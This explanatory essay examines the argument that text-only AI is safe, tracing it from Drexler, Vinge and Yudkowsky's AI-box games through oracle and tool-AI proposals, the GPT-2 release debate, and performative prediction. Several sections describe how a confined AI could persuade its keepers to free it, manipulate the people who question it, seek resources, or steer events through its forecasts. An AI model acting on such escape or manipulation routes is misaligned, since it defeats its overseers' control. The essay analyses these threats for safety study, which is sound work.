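# The argument that text-only AI is safe: its history and how it fails

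## What the argument claims and what it assumes

The argument that text-only AI is safe holds that an AI cannot do serious harm if it can only show text to a reader. The reasoning is that such a system cannot move objects or spend money itself, so its words can cause harm only through a person, who can decline to act on them. Versions of the idea go back to the 1980s, and proposals for confined question-answering machines relied on it long before anyone built a chatbot on a large language model. It reached a wide public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when many people used a fluent chatbot for the first time and wanted to know whether to be afraid of it.

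### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on an enormous collection of writing to take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a probability for each token that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. To produce a paragraph, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a good model will most likely continue with "Neil Armstrong". *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses this example to point out that the model is predicting which words tend to follow those words, so the Moon affects its answer only through what people have written about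 it.

A model that only continues text can't yet hold a conversation. Given a question about the geography of Rwanda, it may well continue with the next question from the same quiz. Developers turn it into a chatbot by wrapping ordinary software around it. Before the user's words, the software inserts a hidden passage that introduces a script between a human and a clever, knowledgeable assistant, with a few sample exchanges. The script stops where the assistant's next line should begin. The model writes that line, and the software shows the user only the new line and adds the user's reply to the end of the script. Companies also train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it plays the helpful assistant more reliably, but its output is still text on a screen.

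An agent is built around the same kind of model, which still only emits tokens. The software developer Simon Willison spent years collecting rival definitions of the word before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes some of its output in an agreed format, which the surrounding software, called the harness, treats as a request to run a search, send an email or execute a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the loop reaches its stopping point.

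The effect of a model's text depends on who or what receives it. In SQL, the language that most business databases accept, the line `DROP TABLE orders;` deletes a table named "orders" and every record in it. Suppose a model produces that line in three offices. In the first, a printer puts it on paper, which does nothing to the database. In the second, an employee reads it on her screen. She may recognise the command and not run it, or ask a colleague whether anyone still uses the table, but she may also be tired, trust the system and paste the line into the database herself. In the third, a harness passes the line straight to the database over a connection that has permission to delete, and the orders are gone before anyone has read the line.

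The text-only argument is about AI output that either sits on a page or goes to a person who decides whether to act on it. Much of the dispute over it concerns how often people follow the output without judging it first, and how soon somebody will connect the AI to a system that executes its output automatically.

### Six premises

People who make the argument usually give two or three reasons and leave the rest implied. Set out in full, it needs six premises.

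1. The only output is text.
2. Text does nothing until a person acts on it.
3. That person can judge the text and refuse.
4. The text adds nothing that is not already public.
5. The system has no stake in what the reader does.
6. The system will stay text-only.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the machine can have consequences only through a human being, and premise 3 adds that this person acts as a filter. Premise 4 is a fallback for when the filter fails. If the reader acts badly on the text but could have found the same information in a library, then the machine has made no difference.

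Premise 5 supports premise 3 because people check output better when its source has no aim of its own. They are then looking for mistakes, as a proofreader does. Someone checking the output of a source with its own aim is more like a customer dealing with a salesman.

Premise 6 is a forecast about what companies will build, and it can suddenly become false without any change in the model. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper about systems that can only produce natural language, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) concede that the boundary of this category is unclear, since anyone could connect the output to physical actuators, devices that turn signals into effects in the world.

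If premise 1 or premise 6 is false of some product, the argument may still be good but not apply to that product. If any of the other four premises is false, a system can do harm even if it is strictly text-only.

### No harm, no catastrophe, or less danger than an agent

Defenders of the argument draw conclusions from it that vary widely in strength. Some hold that a text-only system does no harm at all. Others accept that it may do harm but deny that it could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The weakest claim is that a text-only system is less dangerous than an agent built on the same model.

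Some AI safety researchers have defended the comparison. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's agenda, said that systems that simply output a recommendation to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". It contrasted them with systems that directly control something such as an industrial process, which can cause harms that people may be unable to correct or oversee. Kenton and colleagues cited the paper as a likely reason why researchers had paid so little attention to language systems. They disputed the view that such systems could do little serious harm, pointing to deceptive and manipulative language among other things. But they still thought text-only systems were "arguably safer" than ones that act, because a system restricted to text has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, though they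 noted, drawing on older literature on oracles, that a sufficiently intelligent system might persuade its keepers to give it more. One can therefore accept that text-only systems can do serious harm and still think them safer than agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred experts, gives the main reason for thinking so, which is that agents act autonomously, making it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage.

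These conclusions depend on the premises to very different degrees. "No harm" requires premises 2 to 5 to hold nearly without exception, since one person ruined by something a chatbot wrote is enough to refute it. "No catastrophe" can be true even if many people are ruined, provided that the cases stay separate and the safeguards around the worst weapons hold. The comparison requires little more than that an employee will sometimes reject a bad instruction, such as deleting a table, that a database would have carried out. It is therefore hard to refute, but it leaves open whether the safer of the two systems is safe enough to use.

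### Noah Smith's chatbot

The clearest example of the argument is Noah Smith's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude." Smith published it in Noahpinion, his newsletter, which is mostly about economics. He addressed only the risk of extinction. He accepted that some future AI might kill everyone, but he saw no plausible way for a large language model to do so.

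He begins with autonomy. The AIs of science fiction think all the time, so they can decide to act unprompted, whereas a language model runs only when a person asks it for text. He supposed that if someone paid to leave it running, it would keep producing reams of text. This argument relies mostly on premise 5, that the system has no projects of its own, and also on premise 1, that it could only write about them if it did.

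Smith then quotes a disaster story, partly due to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AIs steal millions from a banking system, trick a laboratory into building a lethal bacterium and pay a stranger to release it. He replies that language models cannot do most of this. They cannot connect to a bank or change their internet address "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". The main clause is premise 1, and the "unless" clause is premise 6. The whole argument depends on premise 6, because the system is safe only if nobody wants the connection. Smith thought engineers might one day build an always-running system with many senses, but that language models were nowhere near it.

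Smith's treatment of robots and nuclear weapons rests on premise 2. He argues that a model can give instructions to a human but not to a robot, because a robot does not act by reading and interpreting sentences unless somebody has designed it in a very silly way. He also imagines the man with the nuclear launch codes asking Bing whether to fire, and points out that anyone that foolish could more easily launch the missiles unaided. The point about missiles still seems right. The point about robots assumed that engineers would keep finding it silly to let a machine act on a model's output. They did not, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists agents and robotics systems among the ordinary types of general-purpose AI. Smith revised his view in 2026.

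Smith relies on premise 4 when he discusses weapons of mass destruction. He says a language model could probably teach terrorists to make them, but only by repeating what it had taken from the web, books or papers, so a determined literature search would have found the same method, perhaps half as fast. He also hopes that terrorists will try it, since chatbots invent things and the terrorists may blow themselves up. The first argument covers correct instructions, which he assumes are already published, and the second covers new instructions, which he assumes are wrong. He does not consider instructions that are both new and correct, or the possibility that a model might help a beginner understand published instructions as well as find them.

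He discusses persuasion at the greatest length, because here he has to defend premise 3. He writes that people already talk each other into self-destruction through cults, despots and online trolling, so if the controls on our worst weapons cannot withstand bad influences, they will fail sooner or later, with or without chatbots. He concludes that we should strengthen the controls. This is hard to dispute as advice about weapons, but as an argument about chatbots it assumes that they are roughly as persuasive and as numerous as the human influences we already face, which would have to be measured.

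His second defence is that a rogue chatbot would have to make the destruction of humanity nearly its first bad request, because after a request like "cut off your left leg", human organisations would hear of it and be on guard. This works for harms that people notice and trace to a machine. It fails when someone is deceived by a letter and never learns that a program wrote it, because he can't warn others about the program.

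A reader objected in the post's comments that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the current chatbots, and that the worry was about what they were a step towards. Smith would have to answer with premise 6, the one he defended least.

### Saba and the system that cannot plan

Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, reached a far stronger conclusion by a different argument. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he wrote that "entities like LLMs can never be harmful". He argued that to cause harm, an entity must have harm as a goal and devise a plan to reach it. A plan consists of subgoals, and the entity must know that it has accomplished one before moving on to the next. For that, it must be able to tell what is now true that was not true earlier. In Saba's view, a language model only multiplies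 and adds numbers and cannot tell what is true, so it cannot follow a plan and therefore cannot be dangerous.

Saba concludes only that a language model does no harm by its own decision. He excludes the harm people do by misusing a thing, such as a rock or a knife, and near the end he grants that gullible readers who trust everything a model tells them may come to harm. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on premise 5, and it is not clear that this premise can support much. Shanahan and colleagues largely agree with Saba about what these models lack, since on their account a chatbot has no agenda and merely plays characters that have one, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote that once an agent can use email or reach a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and that a user it has tricked into sending real money will take little comfort from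 hearing that it was only playing a part.

Saba's argument also has a gap at the step about truth. Shanahan had earlier made a similar point, that a bare language model has no access to an outside reality to check its words against, but he distinguished the bare model from the system around it. Saba's argument does not distinguish them. In an agent, the harness supplies what Saba says is missing. After `DROP TABLE orders;` the database returns a confirmation or an error message, the harness adds that message to the text, and the model's next step depends on which it was. Whether or not this counts as knowing that the subgoal is done, it is enough for the agent to move on to the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it is hard to see how a system could do that without some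 working record of what it had already tried.

The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* covers research with a related argument, that language models do not threaten our existence because they do not reason. Arguments of this kind depend on a limit to what the systems can do, so they need revisiting whenever that limit changes.

### GPT-2

Researchers had already argued about this publicly in February 2019, over a much weaker system. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it had no tools. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model and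 release a much smaller one. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). All of these do harm through text that people read, so OpenAI was rejecting the "no harm" claim for a system that completely satisfied premise 1. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, was also the first author of the 2016 paper that had considered recommendations relatively harmless.

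In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard wrote that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, seeing the model as nothing special and the secrecy as a bid for publicity. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was certain that someone would use the technology for disinformation. He estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000. After setting out both sides, he said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

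The best case against withholding came from Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford and an editor of the online magazine *The Gradient*. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. A bomb kills people whether or not they know about bombs, so society has to restrict access to it. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. This argument extends premise 3 into a theory of how whole populations learn. Stalin's retouched photographs worked because few people knew that photographs could be retouched. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren retouch them, and society was relatively unharmed. Zhang expected the same to happen with text generators.

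*The Gradient* also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The comparison with Photoshop is also weak because knowing about a kind of fake doesn't always protect people from it. Viewers who know that photographs can be faked have reason to doubt a picture of a politician on a bear, but almost everyone has heard of fraudulent email, and some people still send money in response to it.

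Zhang separately argued that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be useful to anyone malicious. In OpenAI's own showpiece, a news story about unicorns, the animals are named for their distinctive horn in one sentence and have four horns in the next.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and the full model nine months after the announcement. By then, its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", adding that misuse would become more likely as such systems' output became more reliable and coherent.

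The sceptics were right that GPT-2 was harmless, but one of them later explained why this should not have reassured anybody. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, went to a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still holds that GPT-2 damaged no one, but says that he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was not very capable, and the guests who worried about its successors had the stronger argument.

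The six premises do not include the system's incompetence. Because GPT-2 was weak, it would have been just as harmless if its readers had been credulous and its developers had connected it to a bank. Its clean record is therefore no evidence that readers judge well or that text is a safe kind of output. The same is true of any other weak system with a clean record.

Looking back five years later, Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the 2019 announcement, concluded that a person can have the right idea about what is coming but will probably get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison noted that by then, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

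## Confined machines, oracles and tools, 1986 to 2014

By the time OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, people had been arguing for more than thirty years about machines that only answer questions. Those machines were imaginary and far more intelligent than any person, so nobody could argue, as sceptics did about GPT-2, that they were too weak to hurt anyone. If such a machine is safe, it must be because it can only answer questions.

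### Drexler, Vinge and "helpful advice"

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He expected superhuman machines in the near future and saw them as a threat to the human status quo, but he thought people could use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge summarised Drexler's proposal, which was to surround the machine with rules or physical confinement so that people could safely examine and use its results.

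Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, compared this to a 1960s idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Drexler added some caution by having keepers inspect whatever the machine produced. This applies premise 3 of the text-only argument (the reader can judge the text and refuse) to a superhuman source.

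Vinge thought physical confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only a narrow data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over a few years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

A machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers has about 114 years to think for every hour that passes for them. If they exchange twenty messages in that hour, it can spend more than five years on each reply. Vinge expected such a machine to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks for the keepers is about 57,000 years for the machine.

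This prisoner escapes because his keepers follow advice that looks good to them but has an effect they did not foresee, so thicker walls would not help. The keepers can't simply ignore the advice, since they built the machine to get advice. In *Technological Singularity*, a variant text of the same essay, Vinge (1993) wrote only that the prisoner would find "a way to escape", which leaves out the keepers' part in it.

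The keepers have advantages that the story leaves out. They set the pace and can study a single page for a year while the machine waits. The machine learns about them only as fast as they type, so it would spend most of its 114 years on the same few messages. Vinge also stressed that speed is different from insight. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. His prisoner is dangerous because he starts with a human understanding of what his masters want and what they will believe. But the keepers' extra time helps only if they can follow what they are reading, and people would want a superhuman machine mostly for results they could not have reached themselves.

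Vinge also assumed that the machine would want to leave, presumably because his readers would. This assumption contradicts premise 5, that the system has no stake in what the reader does, and Vinge gave no separate argument for the assumption. Drexler later criticised this habit of thought in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), observing that studies of superintelligence usually assume a mind inside a rational agent pursuing its own utility, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

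Vinge objected on economic grounds to Drexler's other method, building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that laws against it would only ensure that somebody else achieved it first. This is an early attack on premise 6, the forecast that the system will remain under the restrictions its designers set.

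### The AI-box games

One could reply to Vinge's prisoner example that a keeper can always say no. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a game to test that reply. One player plays a superhuman AI in a sealed computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. They talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper. The payment was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

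Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules after the second game. Several of them make the AI player's task harder:

- He may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game.
- The release must be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count.
- If the gatekeeper accepts a gift that a real machine could use to escape, such as the blueprint for a complex device, that does not count as a release either.
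- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.

Other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up. He alone decides whether to release the AI, and he cannot consult friends or a committee. If he says he is testing the machine's cure for cancer or inspecting its source code, the AI player decides what he finds. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

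Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both men let him out. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he reported three more games for much higher stakes. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing.

The games were about two strong claims. The gatekeeper says he cannot imagine how even a superhuman AI could persuade him once he has made up his mind. Yudkowsky says that such an AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Even one release undermines the gatekeeper's claim, because a human opponent has done what he thought a superhuman one could not. If the rules also banned bribes and tricks, a real machine would have had more ways to win than the human player did.

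The games are very weak evidence about how well people in general resist persuasion, though, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He played the AI in all five. The gatekeepers volunteered, and for a time his policy was to play only people who both advocated confining a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine giving in. The players therefore came from a small circle already absorbed in the subject, and their results don't show how a laboratory's security staff would have done. He also wrote that the later challengers, who offered thousands of dollars, seemed more curious than convinced that they could not be persuaded.

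The secrecy is harder to excuse. Yudkowsky defended it by saying that people who read a transcript would convince themselves they would never have given in. But without transcripts, outsiders can't judge whether whatever persuaded the gatekeeper would have worked if the machine had been real. In the first two games, a gatekeeper who gave in lost $10 or $20. Hal Finney, a reader, suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand about how committed he was. Yudkowsky listed other variants for others to try, including a committee of gatekeepers that had to agree unanimously. A careful organisation would be more likely to use something like a committee, but none of the five games tested one. Researchers couldn't properly measure how persuasive machines were until machines could hold the conversation themselves.

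### Why an answering machine might still need goals

Vinge and the games both assumed a machine that wanted to get out. A natural answer is to build one that doesn't want anything. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people kept proposing this to him. They argued that an AI that just answered questions would need no goals and would not need to be "Friendly", his word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity.

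Yudkowsky replies that hardly any of the strings of text a computer could print are correct answers to a hard question. A machine that reliably finds them must choose what information to gather, how to interpret it, which lines of thought to pursue and perhaps how to improve its own code. It has to be what he calls a powerful optimisation process, something that hits a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. The goal of answering then produces subgoals, such as acquiring information and finding efficient methods.

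He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless to them. When somebody asks the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice that you are pursuing an aim, using a brain shaped by long evolution, and relying on a watch you worked to buy. People likewise imagine the machine's answer without everything that has to happen before it.

His correspondents usually made two more suggestions. The first was to put the machine in a solid box, so that it could affect the world only by talking. Yudkowsky referred them to his games and asked when they had last downloaded a security patch for their brains. The second was to give the machine the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect.

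The trouble with the second suggestion is partly physical and partly mathematical. A computer moves electrons, and its hard drive has a small gravitational pull on the things around it. Those effects are tiny but real, and in a chaotic system such as the weather they can grow. Suppose that an action achieves something worth *u* and has a probability *p* of causing a forbidden effect. With an infinite penalty, its expected value is

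(1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × (−∞) = −∞

for any *p* above zero. Since no action brings *p* down to exactly zero, every action scores the same, including switching off, and the goal no longer tells the machine what to do. Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the proposal, though one he had really heard. A designer could use a finite penalty and count only effects that matter, but then the designer has to say which effects matter, and that was the difficulty that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

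He also asked who would consider the consequences of the answers. An AI that shared human values would warn its users if an answer was likely to destroy something they cared about. An oracle that only answered questions would leave people to foresee the effects of using powers they could not have invented. And before an oracle could correctly provide the code for an AI that always does the right thing, its builders would have had to solve the whole problem of building such an AI.

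Yudkowsky said that building a safe oracle was a large part of the original problem, not that an oracle was impossible. In the comments, a reader stated the objection to premise 2: "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice." The same reader thought that giving advice would be a very slow way to interact with the world, because it keeps people in the loop, and that an oracle's owners would lose out to someone who had built robots.

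The argument about optimisation is good within limits, but it establishes less than it seems to about where the optimisation happens. Something has to search for good answers, either the machine while it works on a question or a training process that finished months earlier and produced a program that computes its reply in a fixed number of steps. A machine that plans how to get more information has a reason to acquire resources. A program trained to give accurate answers might or might not plan in that way, and the accuracy of its answers doesn't show which.

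### Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on oracles

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the oracle more seriously. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness* that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide, because Bostrom thought the idea might be important. In 2012 Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published *Thinking Inside the Box*, the first long academic treatment of the idea.

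Armstrong and colleagues defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The definition covers both a hostile system that is kept confined and a willing one that would stay confined even if it could leave. They preferred either kind to a free agent because they argued that the oracle problem is strictly simpler. An oracle's builders have to make its answers accurate and keep it contained, while the builders of a free agent have to ensure that everything it does, in any situation, is acceptable to the people affected. Oracle builders also have more methods available, since many precautions work only on a confined system, or work better on one.

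Suppose someone asks a machine to end a famine. The free agent must know not to seize grain from a neighbouring country, silence journalists or requisition every truck, along with many other limits that nobody thought to mention. If the oracle overlooks one of these limits, its answer contains a bad suggestion, which a minister reading it may notice.

Armstrong and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic about the methods of control they examined. An oracle talks to people, so it may manipulate them, and they considered this a serious risk with any system that understood people much better than people understood it. Its motivation also remains a danger. A machine whose main goal is to answer correctly may seek more computing power to check its work, or easier questions, and it could get either by controlling the people who ask. Yudkowsky had pictured the extreme case as a universe filled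 with tiny users asking tiny questions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that physical confinement was always worth having but never sufficient, and that the methods for shaping a machine's motives were still immature.

They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. This is a version of the comparison with an agent, the weakest of the three claims made by defenders of text-only systems. It is much less reassuring than Drexler's claim that people could use the results safely, but easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that the reader is a reliable filter or that the machine is indifferent.

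### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute ignored an obvious kind of AI, one that works like ordinary software. The debate had been about how to control a machine that wants things. Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software doesn't want anything, and that most of it already finds the best option and shows it to somebody.

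He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would do best on a measure P, given the data D | The same |
| Step 2 | Display A to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out A |

His example was Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores many possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, or ignore it. The program doesn't score whether the user obeys, so tricking him into taking the route would not raise any score. Some programs can run either way. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television, but it could also list its leading candidates with a score beside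 each.

Karnofsky insisted that such a tool differs from an oracle in a box. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an unfriendly mind that people hoped to control by force or a mind carefully designed to want to be helpful, which might be as hard to build as a Friendly AI. In his view, a tool has no goals, so it isn't trapped. Step 1 finds the action that would maximise P and step 2 describes it, but neither step instructs the tool to maximise anything in the world. He considered it a category error to say that such a program wants something, and he saw no reason to expect step 2 to deceive anyone.

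He knew *Dreams of Friendliness* and thought its passage on optimisation was vague. The passage did not address the comparison with existing software, which often searches enormous spaces of possibilities without developing any preference about the result. He therefore thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. He added that a generally intelligent tool might help people work out how to make an agent safe, and would let them examine its reasoning as they went.

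Karnofsky's argument is the most careful early defence of premise 5. It improves on the claim that an AI can be too simple to have goals, because it sets no limit on how intelligent the tool can be. It does assume that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky admitted that some routes to advanced AI, such as copying a human mind, might not allow this.

The replies mostly concerned step 2. Yudkowsky answered that it was hard to formally specify a tool that could not cause a catastrophe, and Armstrong that it was hard to make a tool communicate the possibilities clearly. A route fits on a screen, and the driver knows roughly what each turn involves, but a plan for running a hospital may have ten thousand parts, and somebody has to decide which twenty to show. If P is the length of the waiting list, the best-scoring plan might shorten the list by making it harder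 for sick people to join. A summary that reads "stricter referral criteria, 40% shorter list" is accurate, and the program has no motive to deceive, but a busy manager may approve the plan without seeing what the criteria will do.

The problem gets worse if the developers improve the summaries by keeping the ones users like best. The program is then selecting text for its effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. Developers can avoid this by having the program score only the plan, as something the user could carry out, and not how well the text persuades her. A plan that would produce excellent results but sounds repellent would then still rank first, and she could reject it. This keeps the program from favoring persuasive text, but a manager could still misunderstand a plan that is presented honestly.

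A second reply was that Karnofsky's safeguard, a person considering the output before acting, weakens as people come to trust the tool. People do consider the first few routes from a new navigation program, especially in streets they know. After a hundred good routes, most will follow the directions without checking them, and the better the tool is, the sooner they stop checking. The program has not changed, but in practice its second step has become the agent's, because the driver carries out A.

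Google Maps also shows how advice can change the facts it was based on. For example, 2,000 drivers might leave a stadium at the same time. The motorway takes 40 minutes however many of them use it. The back road takes 25 minutes when it is empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars. A program that correctly calculates that the empty back road is faster will recommend it to everyone, but if they all follow the recommendation, the journey will take 25 + 2,000/50 = 65 minutes.

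The obvious fix is for the program to account for how its forecasts affect drivers. If it sends 750 of them down the back road, both routes take 40 minutes and the forecasts come true, but nobody gains anything. Total travel time is lowest when it sends only 375, who get home in 32.5 minutes. The other 1,625 must then stay on the motorway, although any one of them would save more than seven minutes by switching, so the program has to hide the faster route from them or persuade them not to use it.

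At this stage the program still only displays routes, but it chooses what to show each driver based on what the drivers will do as a result. The action it calculates in step 1 is now the display itself. Karnofsky's distinction still holds for a program that ignores its own effects, but such a program is accurate only while few people follow it. Researchers have since developed formal designs for oracles that remove any incentive to steer events through their answers.

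Karnofsky had considered the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway. He replied that conventional wisdom already regarded it as extremely dangerous to let a computer act before being sure of it, so a programmer who did so would be greedy and shortsighted, and unlikely to bother with a theory of Friendliness either. His remedy was security measures to stop such people. He assumed that reckless people would build the agents, but commenters expected ordinary commercial pressure to produce them, because people are slow and a tool has to wait for a person at every step. The writer Gwern Branwen later made this argument at length.

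### Bostrom's verdict in 2014

Bostrom returned to both proposals in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a general audience. He was more critical of tools than of oracles. A narrow tool such as a route planner can be safe because its programmers understand the task and have limited what it can output. A tool that could solve almost any problem would have to find solutions its programmers had not thought of, which would require a very powerful search. Bostrom saw two places where that search could go wrong.

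The first is the solution. A search returns whatever scores best by the stated criterion, which may be nothing like what the user meant. Bostrom gave examples from evolutionary search, in which a program generates many designs, keeps the best and varies them. In one example, researchers trying to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, got a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. That result was harmless, but a superhuman search for a way to end a disease might return a plan that meets the criterion just as literally, and a person who doesn't understand the plan might carry it out.

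The second is the search process. A sufficiently powerful search might have to plan its own work, and a plan for finding better solutions could include getting more computing power or preventing people from interrupting it. The program would then contain something that behaved like an agent, although nobody had designed one. Bostrom thought that if this was likely, programmers might do better to build an agent with goals they had chosen and could examine than to let one emerge by accident.

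Karnofsky's supporters could answer that not every search is of this kind. A program that describes the main consequences of a user's own plan also has to find a few apt sentences among an enormous number of possible ones, but it selects them for their accuracy, not for their effect on the world. Some of them also thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky demanded proof, whereas engineers would combine partial safeguards. An engineer can pause a conventional solver mid-run and see exactly what it will do next. This is a real advantage, but it depends on people being able to read the software's workings, and they cannot read a large neural network in the same way.

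Oracles compared favorably with "sovereigns", Bostrom's name for AIs that act freely in pursuit of broad aims. Builders can limit an oracle's abilities as well as shape its goals, but with a sovereign they can only shape its goals. Even an untrustworthy oracle may be useful if people ask it for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. They can also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers.

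Bostrom's main worry about a well-behaved oracle was its owner. One reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* had joked about somebody asking an oracle how to take over the world and getting an answer that would work. Bostrom took that possibility seriously. Even a truthful and perfectly contained oracle would give great power to whoever could question it, and that person might be corrupt or merely foolish. A sovereign with good values could refuse such a person. Bostrom therefore declined to rank oracles as safer than sovereigns in general, and thought the answer would depend on the circumstances in which people used them.

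## Predictions that change what they predict

The forecast that recommended the empty back road became wrong once drivers read it and took that road. Economists argued about this problem long before computers made forecasts. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast may act on it and make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts how economists replied in 1954, using then-new theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence events and still come true.

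A forecast that changes the chance of the event it describes is now called a performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the name to philosophers' "performative utterances", sentences such as "I promise" that perform an act when someone says them.

A forecast can have this effect even if the forecaster doesn't care what happens, so the effect alone does not refute premise 5, the claim that the system has no stake in what the reader does. Whether the premise holds depends on what the system gains from its answers. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy, which is the obvious way to build an honest one, can still have a stake in what people do if they act on its answers.

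### Rewarding accuracy

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that something will happen, and the true probability is *q*. A scoring rule awards points once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if announcing *q* maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other announcement scores as well in expectation. If S(*p*, *q*) is the expected score, a proper rule satisfies S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*.

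A common strictly proper rule is the quadratic score. It takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and subtracts *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain scores 0.92 if it rains and −0.28 if it stays dry. On average, the score comes to

S(*p*, *q*) = 1 − 2(*p* − *q*)² − 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The term with (*p* − *q*)² penalizes error. The last term penalizes unpredictability, and it is greatest when the event has a 50% chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can't change *q*, so she can only reduce the error, and she does best by announcing what she believes.

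Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event after people have read the announcement *p* and reacted. The forecaster's expected score becomes S(*p*, *f*(*p*)), and both penalties depend on the announcement. The forecaster can improve its score by being more accurate, but also by making the event easier to predict.

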